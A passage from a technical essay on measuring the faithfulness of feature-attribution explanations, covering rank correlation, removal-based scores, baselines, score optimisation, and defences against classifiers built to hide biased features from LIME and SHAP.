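Low agreement with other explainers would disqualify LIME as well as attention on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation with other explainers to evaluate attention. They add that two explanations can highlight much the same words and still have a tau near zero. In one of their examples, almost every method marks "technically" as important, yet the average tau is 0.01. Near-ties among unimportant words are a likely cause, but they can't be the only one, because Neely and colleagues report similar results with Pearson's correlation.

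What low agreement does show can be stated exactly. Let $a$ and $b$ be two explanations' rankings and $r$ a reference, all without ties. If $a$ and $b$ put two words in different orders, one of them must disagree with $r$ about those words. Counting pairs gives

$$\tau(a,r) + \tau(b,r) \leq 1 + \tau(a,b).$$

For two explainers with an average agreement of 0.11, the average correlations with the reference therefore add up to at most 1.11, so at least one of them is 0.55 or lower. One explainer might be perfect and the other score 0.11, or both might be no better than chance. Low agreement shows that at least one ranking differs from the reference, but not which one. Concluding that attention is wrong because it disagrees with LIME requires assuming that LIME is right about this model.

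The disagreement may also be harmless, because the inequality assumes a single reference. A linear model's coefficients and contributions can give opposite rankings of its features, and both rankings are correct. Neely and colleagues similarly doubt that every text has one ideal ranking. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, neither is obviously more important.

Jain and Wallace's conclusion has somewhat better support on the BiLSTM, the type of model they used. On the longer film reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients had a tau of 0.65 with each other, although one works by removing words and the other by following gradients. Attention's tau with them was 0.20 and 0.22. When two methods that work differently agree with each other but not with a third, it is reasonable to suspect the third, but the two that agree may share an error. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment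 with the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the effects of steering.

Neely and colleagues accept rank correlation where a true ranking is available. An explainer's output can serve as the reference when a proof shows that it is correct for the model in question, as with slopes and the coefficients of a logistic regression. There is usually no such proof for the models people most want explained.

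### People's judgement

In many evaluations, people supply the reference by marking the words or image regions that matter for a task. Neely and colleagues also recommend, in the 2022 paper, having people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the intended use. That may help in choosing an explanation people can work with, but Carmichael and Scheirer classify comparisons with human annotations as tests of plausibility. If the reference ranking came from people who expect income to matter most, the plausible but false explanation of the lender's classifier would outscore the true one.

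## Scores that need no reference ranking

For most classifiers in use, nobody knows which features they rely on, so there is no reference ranking to compare an explanation with. Evaluators can still remove features and check whether the output changes. If a classifier refused an application because of income, removing income should change the output, and removing a feature the classifier ignores should not. Many fidelity scores rest on this idea. Computing them requires the explanation, the classifier's outputs and a way to remove features, and most of the problems come from how features are removed.

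### Seven scores

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts for the input $x$, such as the probability of refusal for a refused applicant. Evaluators keep that class fixed when they alter the input. Let $R$ be the $k$ features with the highest attributions, $x^{\setminus R}$ a copy of $x$ without those features, and $x^{R}$ a copy with only those features. Evaluators can delete words from a text, but in a table or an image they usually remove a feature by setting it to its value in a baseline $b$, such as zero or an average. The formulas below follow Shanklin and colleagues, who put them in a common notation.

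DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020 for text classifiers:

$$\text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the top features lowers the output. Sufficiency is low when the top features alone keep the output high, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids fixing $k$. Evaluators remove the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to $L$, and average the drops:

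$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R_k})\bigr],$$

where $R_k$ contains the top $k$ features. (Some versions also count the step before any removal and divide by $L+1$.)

These three scores use only the order of the attributions. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity also use their sizes. For faithfulness correlation, evaluators draw random sets $S$ of a fixed number of features and correlate the drop in output with the summed attributions $\phi_j$:

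$$\text{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr).$$

Infidelity treats the attributions as a prediction of how the output will change. Evaluators subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the input and take the mean squared error of the prediction, so lower is better:

$$\text{INFD} = E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Agarwal and colleagues use two scores computed by adding random noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the mean of $|s(x) - s(x')|$, where $x'$ is $x$ with noise added to the features in $R$. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same mean with noise added to all the other features instead. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU.

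### The scores on a linear model

Suppose a lender's risk score is

$$s(x) = 0.4x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.1x_4,$$

where the features are late payments, debts, short job tenure and low savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant has the value 1 on all four, so the score is 1, and the baseline is 0 on all four. Explanation A gives each feature its true contribution. Explanation B swaps the attributions of late payments and savings, so that savings come first and late payments last. Explanation C doubles all the attributions in A.

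With $k=2$, A's top two features are late payments and debts. Removing them lowers the score from 1 to 0.3, so comprehensiveness is 0.7. Keeping only them gives a score of 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.3. B's top two are savings and debts, which give a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.6. For AOPC, removing features one at a time in A's order produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.75. B's order produces drops of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.525. For infidelity, let each perturbation remove one randomly chosen feature. A predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0. B is wrong by 0.3 for two of the four features, so its infidelity is $2 \times 0.09/4 = 0.045$.

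| Score | Better | A: correct | B: two features swapped | C: correct but doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | high | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency, k = 2 | low | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| AOPC | high | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness correlation | high | 1.00 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| Infidelity | low | 0 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| PGI, k = 2, noise of 0.1 | high | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
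| PGU, k = 2, noise of 0.1 | low | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

No score places A below another explanation. But infidelity places C below B, although C ranks every feature correctly and B puts the least important one first. Doubling the attributions doesn't change the main reasons that a refused applicant would see, but a developer who uses the attributions to predict the effect of a change would make larger errors with C.

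Comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot disagree here. When the features' effects simply add up, the features in $R$ and the remaining ones split the total drop between them, so

$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(b) - \text{COMP}.$$

For the two to conflict, the features must interact.

### Off-distribution inputs

A linear formula behaves the same way everywhere, so removing a feature has a predictable effect. A neural network has learned only from ordinary inputs, which don't include images with black patches or reviews with half their words missing. When the output drops after a removal, evaluators cannot tell whether the network lost information it relied on or the drop came from the strangeness of the input. This can make the scores worthless. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that, with plain removal, completely random explanations sometimes score better than explanations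 known to be good.

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to fix this problem. Evaluators remove the top-ranked features from the training inputs, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps like these, the gaps no longer disrupt its predictions. The method takes a lot of computation, because each explainer needs its own retrained model. Zheng and colleagues also point out that removing features can leak information about the class. If an explainer highlights the top of the picture for one class and the bottom for another, the position of the black patch reveals the class, and the new model can be accurate using that alone.

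ROAR has a deeper problem as a test of fidelity, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained model while the explanation describes the original. For the classifier that reads only the first of two identical columns, a correct explanation names that column. When evaluators delete it and retrain, the new model learns from the copy and accuracy does not fall. ROAR therefore comes closer to measuring whether a feature holds information that the rest of the data lacks than whether the original model depends on it.

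Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity, which needs only one round of extra training. Evaluators fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs from which they have removed random parts, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole. The random gaps have nothing to do with any explanation, so they cannot leak its contents. To score an explanation that names $m$ of an input's $d$ parts, evaluators then remove a random selection of the named parts, and never more than the copy has learned to cope with:

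$$\text{parts removed} = \min(\alpha m,\ \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the named parts they would like to remove. With 1,000 parts, 300 of them named, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, they remove 100 parts instead of 150. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy, averaged over many inputs. A companion score removes parts that the explanation did not name, and for a good explanation that loss should be small.

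To find out whether a score works, one needs explanations whose true order is known. Zheng and colleagues made some by taking an explainer's output and replacing more and more of it with noise, usually in six steps from none to all. The score should fall as the noise grows, so a Spearman correlation of −1 between score and noise is perfect. For a standard image classifier, the results for removing the named parts were:

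| Images and original explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal only | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with GradCAM, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity did best overall, but random partial removal without fine-tuning matched it in three of the four rows. In the fourth, random partial removal scored −0.60, which is weak evidence because a random order of six explanations has a standard deviation of 0.45. Results also depend on the data. On short film reviews, plain removal scored −1.00. On sensor readings from boilers, the companion score's correlation with the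 noise, which should be +1, was 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for random partial removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

The test assumes that the original explanation was faithful. If GradCAM's output was mostly wrong about that network, adding noise may not have made it any worse, and a score that failed to reproduce the assumed order could have been right. A score can also detect added noise without being able to tell whether LIME or SHAP is more faithful. The objection to ROAR also applies, less strongly, to fine-tuning, since a model trained on inputs with random gaps may have learned to rely on more features than the original did.

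F-Fidelity can also help estimate how many parts matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 parts are important and the explainer ranks them first. As evaluators lengthen the explanation from 1 part to 50, they remove more of the important parts, and the score rises. Once the explanation exceeds 50 parts and the cap applies, the number of removed parts stays fixed while a growing share of them is unimportant, so the score falls. Zheng and colleagues prove this for an idealised model in which the parts fall into tiers of importance and the explanation consists of exact Shapley values.

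### The choice of baseline

Without any off-distribution problem, evaluators would still have to choose what replaces a removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice can determine which explainer ranks first, even for linear models.

For example, suppose a risk score has weights of 0.5 for debts and 0.3 for late payments, and an applicant's values for them are 0.2 and 1. Setting a feature to zero lowers the risk score by the feature's weight times its value, which is 0.1 for debts and 0.3 for late payments, so an explanation that puts late payments first scores better. If evaluators instead add noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 to a feature, the risk score changes on average by half the weight, whatever the applicant's values. That is 0.25 for debts and 0.15 for late payments, so an explanation that puts debts first scores better.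 Picard and colleagues prove the general version. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, slope times input and two methods that mask features get the best possible scores. With added noise, methods that rank features by slope get them.

When evaluators without a reference ranking pick a baseline, they still choose between a linear model's contributions and its coefficients, perhaps without noticing. That choice determined whether SHAP or LIME looked better in the earlier comparison against a known formula.

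The effect is just as visible in neural networks. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a common image classifier, using 11 baselines that included black, average colour, local averages similar to blurring, and several kinds of noise. They used deletion, which removes pixels in order of attribution and tracks the remaining output, and insertion, which starts from the baseline alone and restores pixels in the same order. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one baseline to the next under deletion, but was much more stable under insertion.

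That stability is no reason to trust insertion, because about 80% of its score came from images that were far off-distribution, judged by their distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Most of deletion's score came from fairly ordinary images. Picard and colleagues infer that insertion mainly measures how quickly the first restored pixels return the image to the kind of input the network was trained on, which matters in much the same way for every baseline.

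They also found that the baselines that removed the most information pushed images furthest off-distribution. A generative model can fill the deleted region more realistically, but it may restore the feature that was deleted. With the classifier that recognises huskies and wolves by the snow, the generative model will use the surroundings to fill the deleted region with snow again, and the score will make snow seem unimportant. The group instead searched for an image that produces zero activity in the network's penultimate layer and used it as the baseline. This achieved a better trade-off between removing information and staying on-distribution than the other baselines did, but it requires a different baseline for every model.

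Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule in *DocXEval*, a comparison of explainers for models that read scanned documents. They replaced random parts of the inputs with each candidate baseline and chose the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every baseline removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the strangeness of the altered input. The trade-off that Picard and colleagues found casts doubt on this, because a baseline can also reduce accuracy only slightly by leaving much of the information in place.

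### What each score tests

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the conflict between scores has a different source from faulty measurement. They write a score for an explanation $e$ as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

Here $\nu$ determines the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs evaluators set against $x$. The assessment rule $\ell$ turns the model's two outputs into a verdict on one comparison. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the verdicts into a single number. Once someone has made these three choices, the score is fixed. The seven scores above come out as follows:

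| Score | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | top features removed | a drop in output | one comparison |
| AOPC | top 1, 2, 3 and so on removed | a drop in output | mean |
| PGI | noise on the top features | a change in either direction | mean |
| PGU | noise on the other features | little change | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the top features kept | output stays high | one comparison |
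| Infidelity | random perturbations | the attributions predict the change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets removed | larger drops for larger summed attributions | correlation |

ROAR does not fit, because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

To prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings, Shanklin and colleagues use a model of four yes-or-no features. All four are present in the input, and the output is 20. One explanation, P, names features 2 and 3, and another, Q, names features 3 and 4. The outputs needed for the comparison are:

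| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| all four | 20 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

Keeping only P's features gives an output of 7 and a sufficiency of 13. Keeping only Q's gives an output of 6 and a sufficiency of 14, so P is better on sufficiency. Removing P's features leaves features 1 and 4, which give an output of 5 and a comprehensiveness of 15. Removing Q's leaves features 1 and 2, which give an output of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 19, so Q is better on comprehensiveness. The two scores disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output. A third explanation has attributions of 12, 3, 2 and 1, which equal the drops in output from removing each feature separately. Its infidelity for single removals is therefore a perfect 0, but its top two features do worse than P's and Q's on both other scores.

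Suppose an applicant has both late payments and large debts, either of which guarantees refusal, and an explanation names only the late payments. Keeping only the late payments still produces a refusal, so sufficiency is perfect. Removing them leaves the debts, which also produce a refusal, so comprehensiveness is zero. A reader would be right to conclude that the late payments were enough for a refusal, but wrong to conclude that the applicant would have been accepted without them.

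Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why scores might disagree: people might have competing concepts of faithfulness, they might apply the same concept to different claims, or they might test the same claim with instruments that make different errors. The paper argues for the second. Its reconstructions reproduce each published score's ranking exactly, so the remaining differences come from the quantity each score defines, not from how well anyone computes it. The paper also argues, independently of the reconstructions, that faithfulness is a form of accuracy and that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A list of attributions does not make a definite claim, because a reader can take it as a prediction of how the output will change, an order of importance, or a short list of decisive features. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which reading applies,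 and the paper works this out for credit-denial notices.

The argument is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as the late-payments example shows, but it is weaker as a general diagnosis. The framework admits only scores that compare a model's outputs on two inputs, so it excludes from the start the rival concept that faithfulness concerns the computation inside the model. The paper restricts its conclusion to the kind of scores it covers. It also allows that the choice of baseline may sometimes be a matter of measurement. Suppose two evaluators both want to know what the network does when a region of an image is missing. If one paints the region black and the other blurs it, they are testing the same claim, and at least one of them may be testing it badly.

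### Agreement among the scores

A proof that two scores can disagree doesn't show how often they do. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an early example from a film review that praises "a cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked four explanations of the same prediction. Under sufficiency, the explanation obtained by leaving out each word in turn came first and LIME's came last. Under a score that counts how many words one must remove to flip the decision, LIME's came first and the leave-one-out explanation came last.

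To choose between scores, Chan and colleagues paired explanations from established methods with random ones and counted how often each score favoured the real one. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers:

| Score | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words removed before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
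| Whether removing the top word flips the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Most of the failures in the last row are ties, because removing a single word rarely flips a decision. This is why the row looks far worse than a coin toss. The highest figures are more troubling, because even the best scores failed to favour a real explanation over random numbers in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those failures may not reflect a flaw in the scores, since some of the real explanations may have been no better than random. But random explanations are easy to beat, and this test gives no evidence that comprehensiveness can separate two serious explainers.

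Saifullah and colleagues used a much larger sample, with 13 explainers, 4 models and 8 datasets of scanned documents. They found strong correlations between the rankings from AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two related scores. Neither infidelity nor monotonicity, which checks whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change in order of attribution, correlated with the others. Monotonicity did not correlate because it gives only a yes or a no, and even tiny fluctuations in the output made the result a no nearly every time. Infidelity did not correlate because it was almost the same for every explainer except the two based on attention. They judge both scores unsuitable for these models.

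This is compatible with what Shanklin and colleagues prove, because scores can agree on average over many explainers and still conflict on a particular pair. It also shows that poor measurement is sometimes the problem, since a score that barely varies between explainers is uninformative whatever claim it was meant to test.

The strong agreement is less reassuring, however, because an error caused by a baseline would affect all the scores that agreed. These scores all replace features with a baseline, and Saifullah and colleagues used the same baselines throughout. They also used those baselines to compute the explanations. Occlusion, which replaces small groups of features with the baseline and records the change in output, ranked as the most faithful method overall. It may be the most faithful, but it had an advantage because its attributions measure nearly the same thing as the scores.

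### Optimising an explanation against its score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that rating each word by the effect of leaving it out gives, by construction, a perfect result on any score that correlates attributions with the effect of removing single words. They then ask why anyone who trusts a score should use LIME or SHAP instead of having a computer search for the explanation with the best score.

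They tried this with the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both averaged over all numbers of removed or restored words. A sentence of 19 words has about $10^{17}$ possible orders, too many to check. But the score is a sum over steps, so a program can build the order from the top down. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best beginnings, extends each of them by every remaining word, keeps the 100 best again, and continues to the end. On film reviews, the results were:

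| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Leaving out each word in turn | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one beginning at each step took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

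Zhou and Shah tested whether an explanation optimised for one score is useless by other standards, and found little sign that it is. The optimised explanation needed the fewest removals to flip a decision, 25% of the words compared with 28% for LIME. It ranked in the middle on correlation with single-word effects. When they added random noise to its ranking, its scores fell only a little faster than those of the other explanations. On one further score, which checks whether the output rises as words return from least to most important, the random explanation ranked first of the seven. They attribute this to a flaw in the score.

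Their most informative check used planted words. They gave reviews random labels and then inserted or replaced words to match, so that only those words could predict the label. Precision is the share of the planted words that an explanation ranks at the top:

| Planted change | Found by search | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One word, one class only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
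| A sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| A sentence, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Replaced words, one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Zhou and Shah conclude that the optimised explanation is competitive and recommend it to practitioners. The table supports "competitive", and it shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency carry information about which words a model uses, since a search guided only by them found many of those words. It does not support treating a higher score as a sign of a more faithful explanation, because the extra score from optimising had little to do with finding the right words. The search clearly beat LIME on the score it optimised, but at finding the planted words it did better once, worse twice and equally well three times.

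The search also means that a high score is no longer an independent check if an explainer's developers have optimised for it, because it then shows that the optimisation succeeded. Zhou and Shah explain that planted words avoid this weakness because the evaluators know which words were planted and the explainer cannot look this up. A score built from the model's answers lacks this protection, since the explainer can send the model the same queries.

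Some developers build explainers around their own tests. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examines DiffIG, an image explainer that steers its search with a reward trained on the same insertion and deletion score its developers use to judge it. DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off, and most of its advantage came from averaging over many attempts. In their own experiments, Kavak and Wachinger found that a simple version of Integrated Gradients matched or beat more elaborate methods once they replaced its black baseline with random noise. A gain that comes from changing an explainer's baseline can therefore be mistaken for an improvement in the method.

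Knowing the best attainable score is also useful because it varies between models. In the linear risk score above, the correct explanation has an AOPC of 0.75. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) compares that model with one whose weights are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. There the correct explanation scores 0.90, only because the model relies on fewer features. Interactions between features also change the limits. Suppose a model adds 0.7 to its output when either of two features is present, and 0.3 when either of two others is present. No feature order can then score above 0.6. If both features of a pair must be present, the best order scores 0.925.

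Edin and colleagues therefore search for the lowest and highest scores that any order could get for the model and input in question, and report

$$\frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

For explanation B, the raw score of 0.525 looks middling, but the possible range is 0.5 to 0.75, so the normalised score is 0.1. The highest attainable score varies between language models at least as much as in these toy examples. On the same short reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Normalising substantially changed which models seemed to have more faithful explanations, but the ranking of explainers within each model stayed much the same. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared raw scores across models.

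## Scoring explanations of a model that hides the features it uses

LIME, SHAP and the scores based on removing features all rely on a classifier's outputs for altered inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can treat these altered inputs differently from ordinary ones, so that it uses race to classify ordinary inputs while its explanations look innocuous. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the COMPAS data with nearly identical results.

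A model that hides the features it uses is a good test of a fidelity score, because the experimenters know which feature decides real cases and can switch the concealment on and off. The score should fall when the concealment is on and rise again if an auditor finds a way around it, and Carmichael and Scheirer measured both changes.

### The experiments

The experiments used three datasets. Each classifier applied a one-line rule based on a protected feature to ordinary cases, but used one or two harmless features to classify the explanation method's queries.

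| Data | Cases | Rule for ordinary cases | Harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | high risk if African-American | one or two random columns |
| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers | good customer if male | loan rate as a percentage of income |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | low violent crime if the white share of the population is above average | one or two random columns |

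The case counts come from *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021), which used the same data. The random columns carry no information about race. When there are two random columns, their exclusive or determines the answer.

For comparison, Carmichael and Scheirer also tested a plain version of each classifier, which applies the protected rule to every input. They explained all of these models with LIME and SHAP and ran ten trials. Most standard deviations were 0.01 or 0.02. Only random elements, such as the explainers' perturbations, varied between trials, so the small deviations don't show that the results would hold for other data or rules.

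The auditor in these experiments sees decisions but no probabilities, and doesn't know what type of classifier makes them. She has a collection of realistic cases that the owner did not use to develop the model.

### Fidelity of the model, the explainer and the detector

The model's fidelity is the share of ordinary cases it decides the same way the protected rule would. Fidelity was 0.99 or 1.00 for models designed to hide the features they use from LIME. It was lower for models designed to hide them from SHAP, between 0.91 and 0.99 on two datasets and 0.83 on German Credit.

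The explainer's fidelity is the rank correlation described earlier, with only the protected feature counted as used.

The third score measures the auditor's anomaly detector, which estimates how normal each answer is for its input. The score is one minus the detector's mean squared error, with ordinary inputs and queries weighted equally. On concealing models it ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. A detector that always returned ½ would score 0.75, and both German Credit results were below this (0.70 with LIME, 0.61 with SHAP). Part of the task is impossible, because a random column gives the same answer as the race rule about half of the time, and in those cases the answer to a query looks normal.

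### How the defence works

The defence tries to remove the misleading answers before the explainer learns from them:

1. The auditor submits her realistic cases and records the classifier's decisions.
2. The explainer makes altered copies of the case it is explaining, and the classifier answers those as well.
3. For each copy, the detector finds the 15 nearest realistic cases. It measures the distance $d_{\text{same}}$ to the furthest neighbour with the same answer as the copy, and the distance $d_{\text{other}}$ to the furthest neighbour with the other answer.
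4. The copy's normality score is $d_{\text{other}}/(d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}})$. If all the neighbours got the same answer as the copy, the score is 1, and if none did, it is 0.
5. The auditor discards every copy that scores 0.75 or less, and the explainer makes new ones until it has enough.
6. The explainer fits its formula to the copies that are left.

Suppose a lender's model refuses women but hides this by answering queries based on income. It accepts an altered copy of a woman's application because the copy has a high income. If the 15 nearest real applications all came from women the lender refused, the copy scores 0 and the auditor discards it.

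The score compares distances and ignores how many neighbours got each answer, which can give odd results. Suppose the lender refused 14 of the 15 neighbours, the furthest of them at a distance of 4, and accepted one at a distance of 1. The method keeps a copy that the model accepts, which scores 4/5, and discards a copy that it refuses, which scores 1/5, even though the lender refused nearly all of its neighbours. The method is therefore most reliable when all the neighbours got the same answer, which is probably common when a single feature decides everything and less common with the complicated classifiers that auditors usually face.

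### Results

The table gives the explainer's fidelity, averaged over the trials:

| Data and explainer | Harmless features | Plain model | Plain model, defended | Concealing model | Concealing model, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| | 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
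| German Credit, LIME | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| German Credit, SHAP | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 1 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| | 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

In all ten comparisons, concealment lowered the score and the defence raised it. The score worked as one would hope on COMPAS and German Credit, where the defended scores were within 0.03 of the plain model's.

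On Communities and Crime, by contrast, concealment lowered the SHAP score only from 0.08 to 0.07. A score that starts at 0.08 has little room to fall, so the small drop doesn't show that the model hid almost nothing. When a plain model uses one feature, exact SHAP values give that feature all of the credit, as they did for the lender's classifier. The low starting score may therefore come from the sampling inside the software, or from how the scorer treats signs and the many attributions at or near zero, so it doesn't show that SHAP was nearly useless to begin with.

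The defence also raised SHAP's score for the plain model, which conceals nothing, from 0.08 to 0.20. So we can't attribute all of the rise from 0.07 to 0.19 on the concealing model to defeating the concealment. It is fairer to compare the 0.19 with the plain model's 0.20 under the same defence. By that standard, the recovery with one harmless feature is nearly complete, but the 0.30 with two harmless features is well above any of the plain model's scores. With LIME, the defence lowered the plain model's score from 0.21 to 0.16. Carmichael and Scheirer describe the defended scores as close to those without concealment, which fits the first two datasets much better than the third.

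We can't tell how near each score is to its maximum, because the maximum depends on the number of features, which Carmichael and Scheirer do not give. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* counts 7 features in COMPAS, 25 in German Credit and 100 in Communities and Crime, before splitting categories into separate columns. With these counts, one used feature and no ties, the maximum scores would be 0.61, 0.34 and 0.17. Six of the Communities and Crime scores in the table exceed 0.17, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Ties could explain the higher scores. For example, if an explainer gave non-zero attributions to only ten of 100 features, and the software gave the other 90 their average rank, a perfect explanation would score 0.33.

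COMPAS has the opposite problem. Chauhan and colleagues say that LIME and SHAP correctly rank race first when the model hides nothing. If LIME ranked race first for every defendant, without ties, a score of 0.31 would imply about 30 features, far more than seven. The scores are still useful for comparing conditions within a dataset, but there is no sound way to convert them into an average rank for race, such as third.

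### What the discarded copies leave behind

With LIME and one harmless feature on Communities and Crime, the defence raised the score from 0.16 to 0.20, almost the plain model's 0.21. But the protected feature only became more common in second place and did not regain first. An auditor who looked at the average score would think the defence had worked, even though anyone reading only the top feature of each explanation would still be misled.

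A likely reason is that the defence cannot remove misleading answers that happen to look normal. Take the lender's concealing model again:

| Altered copy | Answer, by income | Usual decision for similar real cases | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, low income | refuse | refuse | keeps it |
| woman, high income | accept | refuse | discards it |
| man, low income | refuse | accept | discards it |
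| man, high income | accept | accept | keeps it |

In the copies that remain, gender and income predict the answer equally well, so LIME cannot determine which one matters. It may divide the importance between them or assign more to the wrong one.

When the answers to queries depend on the exclusive or of two random columns, neither column alone predicts the remaining answers, but the protected feature does, so a linear formula should attribute the answers to that feature. This would explain why the defended scores on Communities and Crime were so much higher with two harmless features (0.31 and 0.30) than with one (0.20 and 0.19). The rank scores on COMPAS don't show the same pattern, perhaps because the protected feature already ranks first in both conditions.

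A measure that Carmichael and Scheirer call infidelity provides some further support. It is the mean squared difference, over all features, between the attributions for the plain model without the defence and those for the concealing model with it. This is different from the infidelity score used to test explanations by perturbing inputs. On both COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the difference was larger with one harmless feature than with two for both explainers, as one would expect if credit is being split. The largest gap was for LIME on COMPAS, with 0.05 for one harmless feature and 0.00 for two.

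They read these small values as evidence that the defended explanations hardly differ from the originals. That inference is weak when there are many features. If a table has 100 features and the protected feature's attribution drops from 1 to 0 while the others don't change, the average squared difference is just 0.01. They report the same value for LIME on Communities and Crime with one harmless feature, where the protected feature failed to regain first place.

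Discarding altered copies could also mislead an auditor about a model that conceals nothing. Suppose a lender decides by job tenure alone, and most women have short tenure. If the auditor alters a woman's application to show long tenure, the model accepts it. But the auditor may discard this copy if the nearest real cases are mainly women with short tenure, whom the model refused. Without such copies, gender predicts the model's answers better than it should. The defence would then shift the explanation from features the classifier depends on towards features that merely predict its decisions. Carmichael and Scheirer's plain models all decided by the protected feature, so the experiments could not reveal this kind of false accusation.

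### Detecting concealment

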